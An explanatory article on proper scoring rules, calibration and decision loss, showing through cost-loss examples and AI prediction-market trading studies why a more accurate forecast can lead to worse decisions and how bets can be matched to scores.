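# Scoring AI forecasts and judgments by the loss of the decisions they feed

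## What does it mean to score a forecast, and what does a decision add?

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a borrower defaults. To judge a forecaster, statisticians collect many forecasts and compute a score by comparing them with the outcomes. The practice began in meteorology and has spread to medicine, finance and the testing of AI systems, where the system with the better average score over a set of past questions is usually considered the better forecaster. This average is appealing in large part because anyone can compute it without knowing what the forecasts are for. But people want forecasts in order to act on them, and the loss from a wrong forecast depends on what they do with it.

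### Scoring rules and honest reports

A forecaster reports a probability x for an event, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function S(x, y) that assigns a loss to each forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The two best-known rules are the Brier score, (x − y)², and the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the Brier score is 0.09 and the log score is 0.36. If it stays dry, they are 0.49 and 1.20.

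The Brier score dates from 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general requirement. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability p, the expected loss from reporting x is p·S(x, 1) + (1 − p)·S(x, 0). A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, reporting x = p minimizes this expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report also minimizes it.

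For the Brier score a line of algebra settles the matter:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report x, and the term (x − p)² is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Absolute error, |x − y|, looks just as reasonable and fails. Its expected value is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

which is a straight line in x, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) points out. A straight line has its lowest point at one end. If p is above one half the line slopes downward, and the best report is 1. With p = 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.42, while one who claims certainty expects only 0.30. Under the Brier score the same exaggeration raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.30. A developer who tuned a model to minimise absolute error would be teaching it to round its beliefs to 0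 or 1.

The plain error rate falls between these cases. It assigns a loss of 1 when the forecast is on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. If p = 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3, and so does one who reports 0.51 or 0.99. The rule is proper because no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because many dishonest reports do equally well.

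Requiring a proper score narrows the choice of score but doesn't settle it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four services' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, using the Brier score and the log score, which are both strictly proper. On the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.184) beats Trinity College Dublin (0.193). On the log score, Trinity does better, with 0.587. The Korean agency's log score is infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to what then happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record.

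### The convex function behind every proper rule

All proper scoring rules share one construction. McCarthy described it for events with finitely many outcomes, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a version for outcomes of any kind. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving aside technical conditions, the theorem states that a rule is proper exactly when some convex function φ generates it through the formula

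S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

give or take a term that depends on the outcome alone. A convex function is one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, and φ′(x) is its slope at x. The rule is strictly proper exactly when φ is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. Taking φ(t) = t² gives y² − x² − 2x(y − x), which is (x − y)², the Brier score. Taking φ(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives the log score.

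To see why this works, we can picture the curve φ over the interval from 0 to 1, with a tangent touching it at the forecaster's report x. The loss is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at the outcome, 0 or 1. If these outcomes have probabilities 1 − p and p, the expected loss is the average height of the curve at the two outcomes minus the average height of the tangent there, both weighted by those probabilities. The curve's average does not depend on the report. The tangent's average is its height at p, because the tangent is a straight line. The forecaster therefore wants the tangent to be as high as possible at p. No tangent to a convex curve rises above the curve, and the tangent drawn at p touches it there, so x = p is the best report.

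Conversely, every proper rule can be generated from a convex function. For any fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in the true probability p. Under a proper rule, reporting p gives the lowest expected loss, so an honest forecaster's expected loss follows the lower edge of all these lines. That edge is a concave curve, one that bends downward, and its negative is a convex function that generates the rule. For the Brier score the concave curve is p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when p is one half. It measures how hard the event is to predict, even for someone who knows its true probability.

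What remains after subtracting this unavoidable part is the price of a wrong report:

φ(p) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(p − x)

Mathematicians call this quantity the Bregman divergence between p and x. It is the extra loss a forecaster should expect from reporting x when the true probability is p. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only when x = p. For the Brier score it equals (x − p)², so an error of nine percentage points adds 0.0081 to the expected loss wherever it occurs. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends heavily on where the error occurs. Reporting 41% when the true probability is 50% adds about 0.016, while reporting 1% when it is 10% adds about 0.144, nearly nine times as much. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing which errors count as large, and the requirement of honesty doesn't determine that choice.

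### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People often ask that a forecaster be calibrated, which is a simpler requirement than a low score. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it reports.

In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who reports a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. A second forecaster reports 90% on 20 of the days, and rain falls on 18 of them. On the other 80 days the second forecaster reports 15%, and rain falls on 12. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better average Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.21. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts that repeat the historical record, which are calibrated by construction but often too vague to be useful.

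Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, which shows why two forecasters score differently. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, here 0.21. Discrimination is the improvement from separating likely cases from unlikely ones, here 0.09 for the informative forecaster and zero for the constant one. In the solar flare data, Trinity separated flare days from quiet days better than the Korean agency did (discrimination of 0.052 against 0.035 on the Brier score), but its greater miscalibration (0.034 against 0.007) more than cancelled that advantage. A user who can correct the stated probabilities before using them may do better with Trinity's forecasts, despite their worse score.

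### Bringing in the decision

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between forecasts and what the forecaster believes, quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency and measure quality. Measuring value requires a decision problem, which is a set of possible actions with a loss for each pair of action and outcome.

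Meteorologists' standard example is the cost-loss problem. A fruit grower can heat an orchard to protect it from frost for C = $2,000. If frost comes and the heaters are off, the grower loses L = $10,000 of fruit. Heating prevents the whole loss, and it can be worthwhile only because C is smaller than L.

| | No frost | Frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | 0 | L |

If the probability of frost is p, protecting costs C for certain, and not protecting has an expected cost of pL. Protecting is cheaper when pL > C, or p > C/L. For this grower the threshold is 20%. At a 30% chance of frost, leaving the heaters off has an expected cost of $3,000, so heating is the better choice. At 15% the expected cost is $1,500, so leaving them off is better. Roulston and Smith apply the same table to the boy who cried wolf, where C is mostly the work that villagers leave undone while they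 run up the hill, and L is the part of the flock that the wolf takes.

Some of this expense is unavoidable, because even a grower with perfect foresight pays C for heating when frost comes. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, subtract what a perfect forecast would have cost, which leaves only the expense due to error. Heating on a frosty night then has an error cost of C − C = 0, and doing nothing on a mild night also has an error cost of zero. A false alarm has an error cost of C, because perfect foresight would have cost nothing. A miss costs L, but perfect foresight would have cost C, so the error cost is L − C. For the grower, the error cost is $2,000 for a false alarm and $8,000 for a miss.

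Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice of action, so we can set L to 1 and write c for C/L. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Protecting risks a false alarm, with expected error cost (1 − p)c, and not protecting risks a miss, with expected error cost p(1 − c). Protecting has the lower expected error cost exactly when p > c. This is the same threshold as before the subtraction, because the amount subtracted depends only on the weather. When c = ½, both errors cost ½, so the average error cost is half the error rate. Ranking systems by error rate therefore implicitly assumes that false alarms and misses cost the same.

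### Acting as if the forecast were true

The losses from errors can be used to score forecasts once a rule links each forecast to an action. The usual rule is to act as if the forecast were true. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps: specifying the loss for every action and outcome, finding the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, and scoring the forecast by the loss that action actually incurs. This score is the forecast's decision loss.

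Decision loss is always a proper score. A forecaster who believes p and reports p triggers the action with the lowest expected loss under p, so no other report can lower that expected loss. Decision loss is usually not strictly proper, because different reports can trigger the same action. The fruit grower lights the heaters at both 21% and 95%, so the grower's loss is the same for either report.

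In the rain example, how much the informative forecast helps a user depends on the user's threshold c. A user with c = 0.2 who follows the constant forecast of 30% protects every day and has 70 false alarms, for an average loss of 0.14. With the informative forecast, the same user has 2 false alarms and 12 misses, and the average loss falls to 0.10. But a user with c = 0.1 protects every day with either forecast, because both of the informative forecast's probabilities (15% and 90%) are above the threshold. The average loss is 0.07 in both cases, so the informative forecast's better Brier score (0.12 against 0.21) doesn't help this user. With other numbers, the forecast with the better score can even lead to the action with the higher loss.

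Real users may distrust a forecast's source, correct for its known tendencies or combine the forecast with what they already know, rather than take it at face value. Gerding and colleagues therefore use the rule to evaluate forecasts, not to describe how health officials behave. They also assume that the action does not change the outcome's probability. This holds for hospital beds and ventilators, which meet a need that arises anyway, but not for vaccines, which would change how many people fall ill. The cost-loss problem relies on the same assumption, since heating an orchard saves the fruit without changing the chance of frost.

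### Where AI forecasts and judgments meet decisions

Developers of AI weather models already report results in these terms. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a Google DeepMind model for medium-range forecasts, supplements the Brier score with "relative economic value", because the Brier score does not account for the rule users will follow when they act on a forecast. Relative economic value is the saving from the actual forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one, with both measured against the best fixed policy (always protect or never protect). For the informative rain forecaster, the share is 29% for a user with c = 0.2 and zero for a user with c = 0.1. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies the measure to an AI system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead. The system's probability is the share of its simulated futures in which rain exceeds a given rate. For each cost ratio,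 the evaluation tries every attainable probability threshold and keeps the one with the highest value. The result therefore applies to a user who has learned how to correct the system's probabilities, and it may overstate the system's value to anyone who uses them uncorrected.

Machine judgments feed into decisions in the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues list spam filtering, credit approval and predictions of reoffending among the common uses of probabilistic classifiers. In each case, someone decides whether to block an email, lend money or detain a person based partly on a predicted probability. A language model's verdict that a piece of code is safe also feeds into a decision when someone merges or rejects the code because of it.

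In prediction markets, the loss is measured in dollars. A contract that costs q and pays 1 if an event happens is a cost-loss problem with c = q. Ignoring fees, someone who buys loses q if the event doesn't happen, and someone who declines misses a gain of 1 − q if it does. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI forecasting agent real money to trade for a month on Kalshi, a large exchange for such contracts, and it made a profit. They derived its bets from a proper scoring rule because good forecasts alone had not been enough to make other agents profitable. On an earlier leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, every agent lost money, including several whose forecasts had scored better than the market's prices.

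## How can a more accurate forecast lead to a worse decision?

Suppose a warehouse has a 10% chance of flooding tonight. Moving the stock upstairs costs $8,000, and a flood that reaches the stock costs $100,000. This is the cost-loss problem again, so moving the stock is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above the threshold of 8%. One forecaster puts the chance at 7% and another at 30%. The 7% forecast is far closer to the truth. It adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score and 0.006 to the expected log score, while the 30% forecast adds 0.04 and 0.116. But an owner who believes the 7% forecast leaves the stock where it is, at an expected cost of $10,000, while an owner who believes the 30% forecast moves it for $8,000.

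Every forecast above 8% leads the owner to move the stock, which is the right choice, so the exaggerated forecast does no harm. The forecast of 7% is only three points too low, but it falls below the 8% threshold, so the owner wrongly leaves the stock where it is.

Decision loss is still a proper score here, since a forecast of 10% also leads the owner to move the stock. But a proper score doesn't guarantee that the closer of two wrong forecasts does better.

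The size of a forecast's error limits how much it can cost the owner. A forecast on the wrong side of the threshold costs $100,000 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, here 0.02, or $2,000. The threshold lies between the true probability and the forecast, so that distance is never larger than the forecast's error. A forecast that is three points off can therefore cost this owner at most $3,000, while one that is twenty points off can cost up to $20,000 but may cost nothing. The 7% forecast is better for a neighbor who faces the same flood but would pay $20,000 to move the stock. It leads to an expected cost of $10,000, while a forecast of 30% leads the neighbor to spend $20,000.

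### The same reversal in a market

In a prediction market, a contract's price is the threshold between betting for an event and betting against it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.6 and its contract costs 0.5. Forecaster A reports 0.45 and forecaster B reports 0.9. The expected Brier score is 0.15² + 0.24 = 0.2625 for A and 0.3² + 0.24 = 0.33 for B. Lower is better, so A is more accurate. (The paper calls A's score "higher" because it subtracts both numbers from 1 at this point.) But A's forecast is below the price, so A pays 0.5 to bet against the event. That bet wins 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.1. B's forecast is above the price, so B buys the contract and has an expected profit of 0.1.

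Both forecasters are less accurate than the market, whose price of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A had to be less accurate because its forecast is on the wrong side of the price. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected loss on a yes-or-no event grows as the forecast moves away from the true probability in either direction, and a forecast on the wrong side of the price is farther from the true probability than the price is, in the same direction. A forecaster with a better expected score than the price on a single yes-or-no event is therefore on the right side of it, and makes an expected profit by betting that way, before trading costs. A forecaster can beat the market and still lose money on average only if the event has more than two outcomes, there is a series of bets, or trading is costly.

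### Beating the market and losing money

Gu and colleagues construct an event with three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Market price | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Forecast | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Both the forecast and the prices are badly wrong, but the forecast is more accurate, with squared errors that add up to 1.12, against 1.33 for the prices. Suppose a trader bets only on the outcome where the forecast differs most from the price. That is outcome 1, where the difference is 0.51, so the trader pays 0.10 for a contract worth 0.05. The forecast's real advantage over the market is on outcome 2, but the trader doesn't bet on it because the difference there is slightly smaller, at 0.50.

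The other losing case uses the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities it uses are true. The prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the forecast is 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The forecast again beats the prices, but a Kelly bettor expects to lose 28 cents of every dollar because the rule assumes the forecast is true, and here it is far from the true probabilities.

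Yes-or-no events can produce the same result when a trader bets on many of them. Take ten contracts that each cost 0.5. On one, the forecast and the true probability are both 0.9. On the other nine, the forecast is 0.45 and the true probability is 0.6. The forecaster's total expected Brier score is lower than the market's by 0.16 − 9 × 0.0125 = 0.0475. A trader who buys one contract in each market, on the side that the forecast favors, expects to gain 0.4 once and lose 0.1 nine times, for a net loss of 0.5 on a stake of 5. The nine errors add little to the average score because the forecasts are only slightly on the wrong side of the price, but the trader stakes as much on each of them as on the one large success.

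### A bet that matches the score

Gu and colleagues show how to choose bets so that a better score always means a profit, leaving trading costs aside. Let x be the forecast, q the price and y the outcome, and let φ be the convex function that generates a proper scoring rule S. Their "proper" bet buys φ′(x) − φ′(q) contracts, where a negative number means a bet against the event. Each contract gains y − q, so the profit is

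(φ′(x) − φ′(q))(y − q)

The score gap is the market's score minus the forecaster's, which is positive when the forecaster does better. By the formula for S,

S(q, y) − S(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(q) + φ′(x)(y − x) − φ′(q)(y − q)

Writing y − x as (y − q) + (q − x) and collecting terms gives

S(q, y) − S(x, y) = (φ′(x) − φ′(q))(y − q) − [φ(q) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(q − x)]

The first term on the right is the profit, and the bracket is the Bregman divergence between the price and the forecast. Therefore

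profit = score gap + Bregman divergence

The divergence is never negative, so a forecaster who scores better than the market makes a profit. Because the identity holds for each outcome separately, it also holds for the total over any record of past events, even if the true probabilities are unknown.

For the Brier score, the bet is 2(x − q) contracts and the divergence is (x − q)². In the three-outcome example, the trader buys outcome 1 and bets against outcome 2 in nearly equal amounts, for an expected profit of 0.72 (a score gap of 0.21 plus a divergence of 0.51). In the ten-market example, the trader buys 0.8 contracts where the forecast is 0.9 and only 0.1 in each of the other markets, which turns the expected loss of 0.5 into an expected profit of 0.23.

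The identity also explains how an inaccurate forecaster can profit. Yang and colleagues' forecaster B, whose numbers Gu and colleagues also use, buys 0.8 contracts and has an expected profit of 0.08, which is a score gap of −0.08 plus a divergence of 0.16. If the price is the true probability, the expected score gap is exactly minus the divergence, so the expected profit is zero whatever the forecast. A forecaster who disagrees with the market therefore has a positive expected profit only if the disagreement lowers the expected score by less than the divergence.

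A second theorem covers other betting strategies. Rescaling the bets, or buying an equal number of contracts on every outcome, makes no real difference. But if a strategy differs from the proper bet in any other way for forecasts arbitrarily close to the price, there are true probabilities for which the forecaster is more accurate than the market and the strategy loses money in expectation. Both theorems cover only whether the expected profit is positive, not how large or risky it is.

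In a real market, a large order also pushes the price up as it fills, which reduces the profit. The guarantee holds if the divergence is large enough to cover this extra cost. In an automated market, where a formula based on a scoring rule sets the price, the divergence equals the extra cost, so the expected profit is just the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, match buyers with sellers instead, so the divergence has no fixed relation to the cost of trading.

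### Eighteen models on past markets

Gu and colleagues tested the bets on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models for Kalshi and Polymarket events that had already been settled. They simulated trades at the buying and selling prices of the time, assuming that every order filled without moving the price. The table shows some results for the Brier bet, in cents per dollar staked. Letters mark different prompts for the same model, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

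| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 |

Five of the eighteen scored better than the market, and all five made a profit. GPT-5.5 (B) scored worse than the market and still returned 16.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 33.3%. If the prices had been right, its disagreements should have worsened its score by about 32 cents per dollar. They worsened it by 15, so the model was partly right to disagree. Its inaccuracy is less certain than its profit, because its shortfall against the market is within the margin of error on the average Brier score without stake weighting. GPT-5.4's two terms almost cancel, as we would expect if it were betting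 against accurate prices.

The choice of bet mattered most for the good forecasters. With equal stakes on every market, Claude Fable 5's forecasts would have returned about 2% instead of 29%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (B)'s about 9% instead of 39%. Full Kelly betting on the Gemini forecasts lost the whole bankroll. For models that scored worse than the market, the Brier bet was usually no better than equal stakes, and the theorem does not imply that it should be.

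The live test on Kalshi was much smaller. The agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, started with $200 and finished with $360.67 after 26 days in April and May 2026, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. One market, on the level of the US petroleum reserve, produced $45.65 of the $160.67 profit. The agent paid $26.31 in fees, and 160 of its 396 orders did not fill. So the method can make money after real costs, but we can't tell how much of the profit came from the method, because the test used one account for one month, with no second account betting by another rule. The authors say they did not set out to establish a reliable trading advantage. They also dropped one market that was not covered by the exclusions they fixed in advance, whose rules did not specify which ranking would settle it.

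Some of the people involved have a commercial interest in the result. One author works at Kalshi Research, part of an exchange that charges fees on trades and benefits if people believe that good forecasts earn money there. Sooth Labs, which helped collect the forecasts, was raising about $50 million in April 2026 to build forecasting models for businesses, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The identity is simple algebra and doesn't depend on these interests, but someone else should replicate the returns.

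### What trading profit mixes in

Prophet Arena, built by Yang and colleagues, is the leaderboard on which every agent lost money. Its rule bets one dollar on whichever side of a contract looks like better value, however small the difference. Over 1,367 events, most of them in sports, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for market prices, but got back only 94.3 cents per dollar bet. The lead in accuracy is well within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that a better forecaster lost money. It does show that a model can match the market's accuracy and still lose money under this rule.

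In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each and let them place their own bets on Kalshi for 57 days from January 12, 2026. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. A test version of Grok 4.20 won 51.9% of the bets it held until the outcome, the highest share of the six, but lost 20.0% of its money. GLM-4.7 won only 30.9% of such bets and had the smallest loss, 16.0%. The share of bets won is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because contracts bought for 20 cents break even if one in five pays off. Zhang and colleagues did not score the models' probabilities, so we can't tell from their results how much of the losses came from bad forecasts.

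Their records do show what else affected the result:

- **Bet size.** Grok 4.20's largest loss on a settled bet was $927.64. It also lost 9% of its account in a single session when several related bets went wrong together.
- **Timing.** The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome, and these early exits generally did worse than the positions they held. GLM-4.7's largest win on a settled bet was $18.24, and its largest loss was $367.80.
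- **Trading costs.** The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 has lost 2 cents without any change in its forecast. The exchange also charged fees, and many orders found no one to trade with.

The choice of markets may matter even more. Zhang and colleagues report average losses of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks. On Kalshi, the models had to choose from a fixed list, and 71% to 97% of their settled positions were bets on the weather. On Polymarket, they could search the whole exchange, and one model never placed a bet.

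Zhang and colleagues present profit as a test of whether a model predicts well when the crowd does not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object that profit combines accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Their benchmark instead uses the score gap, the difference between each agent's Brier score and that of the market price when forecasts are due. This removes the effect of trading skill but requires a large sample. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 settled predictions, and that an edge half that size takes about four times as many. By comparison, Gu and colleagues' live agent traded in 129 markets.

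Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model to predict whether the Bitcoin market would rise, fall or stay roughly flat the next day. Training made the model more accurate, but its trades earned less. They blame the training objective, which ignored risk and the size of price movements. A trader who is right on nine days when the price moves 1% and wrong on one day when it moves 12% is 90% accurate but loses money.

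### Separating bad forecasts from bad rules

A disappointing result can come from forecasts that fall on the wrong side of a threshold, or from a poor rule for turning forecasts into actions. We can tell which by changing either the forecasts or the rule and keeping the other fixed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, applied five betting rules to the same archive of Polymarket prices and forecasts from their own trading agent. Staking $10 on every forecast that showed an expected profit lost 10.7%. Dividing the same total in proportion to the difference between forecast and price lost 55.5%. The agent's full rule gained 15.9%. It removed trades with out-of-date prices, low confidence, few available contracts or too much money on one event, then staked a quarter of the Kelly amount on those that remained.

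The forecasts never changed, so the rule accounts for the whole spread. But the best rule made only 42 trades, some of which Wang and colleagues valued at market prices because the events had not been settled. The forecasts were also poor. Their average Brier score was 0.329, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the profit may not last. The rule that lost 55.5% resembles Gu and colleagues' Brier bet, except that it makes the number of dollars, rather than the number of contracts, proportional to the disagreement. A dollar buys many more contracts when they are cheap, so sizing bets in dollars puts much larger bets on long shots.

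Sometimes changing either the bet or the forecasts is enough. In the ten-market example, the trader with equal stakes expects to lose 10% of the money staked. The trader could instead expect to gain 27% by keeping the forecasts and switching to the Brier bet, or 26% by keeping equal stakes and correcting the nine forecasts from 0.45 to 0.6.

The warehouse owner has less room to adjust because, with only two actions available, the owner can't make a smaller bet when the forecast is close to the threshold. Moving the stock whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 8% is already the best rule for anyone who knows the true probability. An owner who had learned from past floods that the forecaster underestimates the risk could move the stock at 6% instead. Without that knowledge, only a forecast that is more accurate near 8% would help.

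## Which decisions does a general accuracy score stand for?

The warehouse owner and the neighbor face the same flood, but the 30% forecast is better for one and the 7% forecast for the other, because they have different thresholds. A public forecast may have thousands of users with different thresholds. A general accuracy score doesn't refer to them, but every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of their decision losses, with a weight for each possible threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. In 1989 Mark Schervish recognized that it adds up the losses from different decision problems.

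### Adding up the users

In the cost-loss problem with L set to 1, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c for a user with threshold c. When the forecast is x, users with thresholds below x protect themselves and the rest do not. If the event doesn't happen, everyone who protected has a false alarm. If it happens, everyone else has a miss. Let w(c) be the weight on users with threshold c. Their weighted losses add up to

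∫₀ˣ c w(c) dc if the event doesn't happen, and

∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if it does.

With equal weight on every threshold, w(c) = 1, these integrals are x²/2 and (1 − x)²/2, each half the Brier score. If the forecast gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, users with thresholds above 0.7 have no protection. Their losses add up to 0.045, half the Brier score of 0.09.

With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals are −log(1 − x) and −log x, which is the log score.

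The same calculation works for any proper rule. If φ is the smooth convex function that generates the rule, Taylor's theorem gives

φ(1) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(1 − x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) φ″(c) dc

The left side is the rule's loss when the event happens, and the right side is the sum above with w(c) = φ″(c). The case where the event doesn't happen works the same way. The weight on a threshold is therefore the curvature of φ there, which is never negative for a convex function. A sharp corner in φ concentrates weight on a single threshold. The error rate has one corner, at ½, and no weight anywhere else. A score made for one known decision has the same form.

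When the true probability is p and the forecast is x, only users whose threshold c lies between p and x choose the wrong action, and each loses |p − c| in expectation. In the flood example, the 7% forecast misleads users with thresholds between 7% and 10%, such as the warehouse owner. The 30% forecast misleads those between 10% and 30%, such as the neighbor, and does more harm in total.

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, interpret w(c) as the spread of thresholds among the people a forecaster wants to inform. In their example, a fisherman stays in port if the chance of a storm is above 25%, and a restaurant owner cuts staff if it is above 75%. The Brier score gives these two thresholds equal weight, as does the log score, whose weights are symmetric around ½. Elliott and colleagues see no general reason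 for this symmetry. For example, when a government decides whether to admit a plant that may turn out to be invasive, a symmetric rule gives importers' losses as much weight as the public's.

The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme thresholds. Flores and colleagues show that the log score weights thresholds uniformly on the log-odds scale, log(c/(1 − c)). Thresholds between 1% and 10% therefore get slightly more total weight than those between 10% and 50%, whereas under the Brier score they get less than a quarter as much. The log score's large weights near zero also explain why the Korean Space Weather Agency's log score was infinite. When a flare follows a forecast of zero, users at every threshold miss it, and their weighted losses add up to infinity.

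Most machine-learning evaluations use neither score. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of those conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported plain accuracy, which is one minus the error rate.

### Choosing the weights

In 2005 Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen proposed a family of scoring rules that lets the evaluator choose the weights with two numbers, α and β:

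w(c) = c^(α − 1) (1 − c)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β) is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Setting α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score. As α and β both approach zero, the shape of the weights approaches that of the log score's weights. The average threshold is α/(α + β), and larger values of α and β concentrate the weight around it. Beta(2,8), for example, has an average threshold of 0.2 and puts 56% of its weight on thresholds below 20%, compared with 20% for the Brier score. Beta(8,8) puts 57% of its weight between 40% and 60% and almost none below 20%. Both rules are strictly proper, so an evaluator can favor some users without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities.

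This simple description applies only to yes-or-no events. With three or more outcomes, a single threshold no longer describes a decision. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, based on older results in convex analysis, that no comparable one-parameter family of elementary decisions seems feasible.

### Loss at every threshold

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the average loss at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. The area under a forecaster's curve is half the forecaster's average Brier score, and weighting the thresholds before taking the area can give any other proper score, given the right weights.

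One forecaster dominates another if its curve is never higher. The dominant forecaster then does at least as well under every proper rule, since no proper rule has negative weights. In the rain example, the informative forecaster dominates the one who reports 30% every day. Their curves coincide at thresholds below 15% and above 90%, and the informative forecaster's curve is lower in between. More generally, a calibrated forecaster who uses more information dominates a calibrated one who uses less.

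Checking for dominance on past data takes a finite number of comparisons. No user changes action between two neighboring forecast values, so each curve is a straight line there. We therefore only need to compare the curves just on either side of each forecast value.

Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues compared ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public predicting 21 world events, and found that one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. They also compared real forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters. A panel of professional forecasters had a lower loss at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates. The panel had news from the current quarter that the model lacked, but the panel's advantage was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

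Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can have curves that cross. Suppose that 20 of 100 borrowers will default. One credit-scoring system uses employment records. It gives 20 borrowers a 60% chance of default, and 12 of them default. It gives the other 80 a 10% chance, and 8 default. Another system uses savings. It gives 40 borrowers no chance of default, and none default. It gives the other 60 a one-in-three chance, and 20 default. A lender refuses a loan if the chance of default is above the lender's threshold. The average losses are:

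| Lender's threshold | Employment system | Savings system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Lenders with thresholds below 20% should use the savings system, and those with thresholds between 20% and 60% should use the employment system. The employment system has the better Brier score (0.120 against 0.133), but the savings system has the better log score (0.382 against 0.395) because the log score puts more weight on low thresholds.

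### When proper scores must agree

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) shows that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way, on average over the long run, if one has all the information the other has, both use models of the correct form, and neither model contains errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

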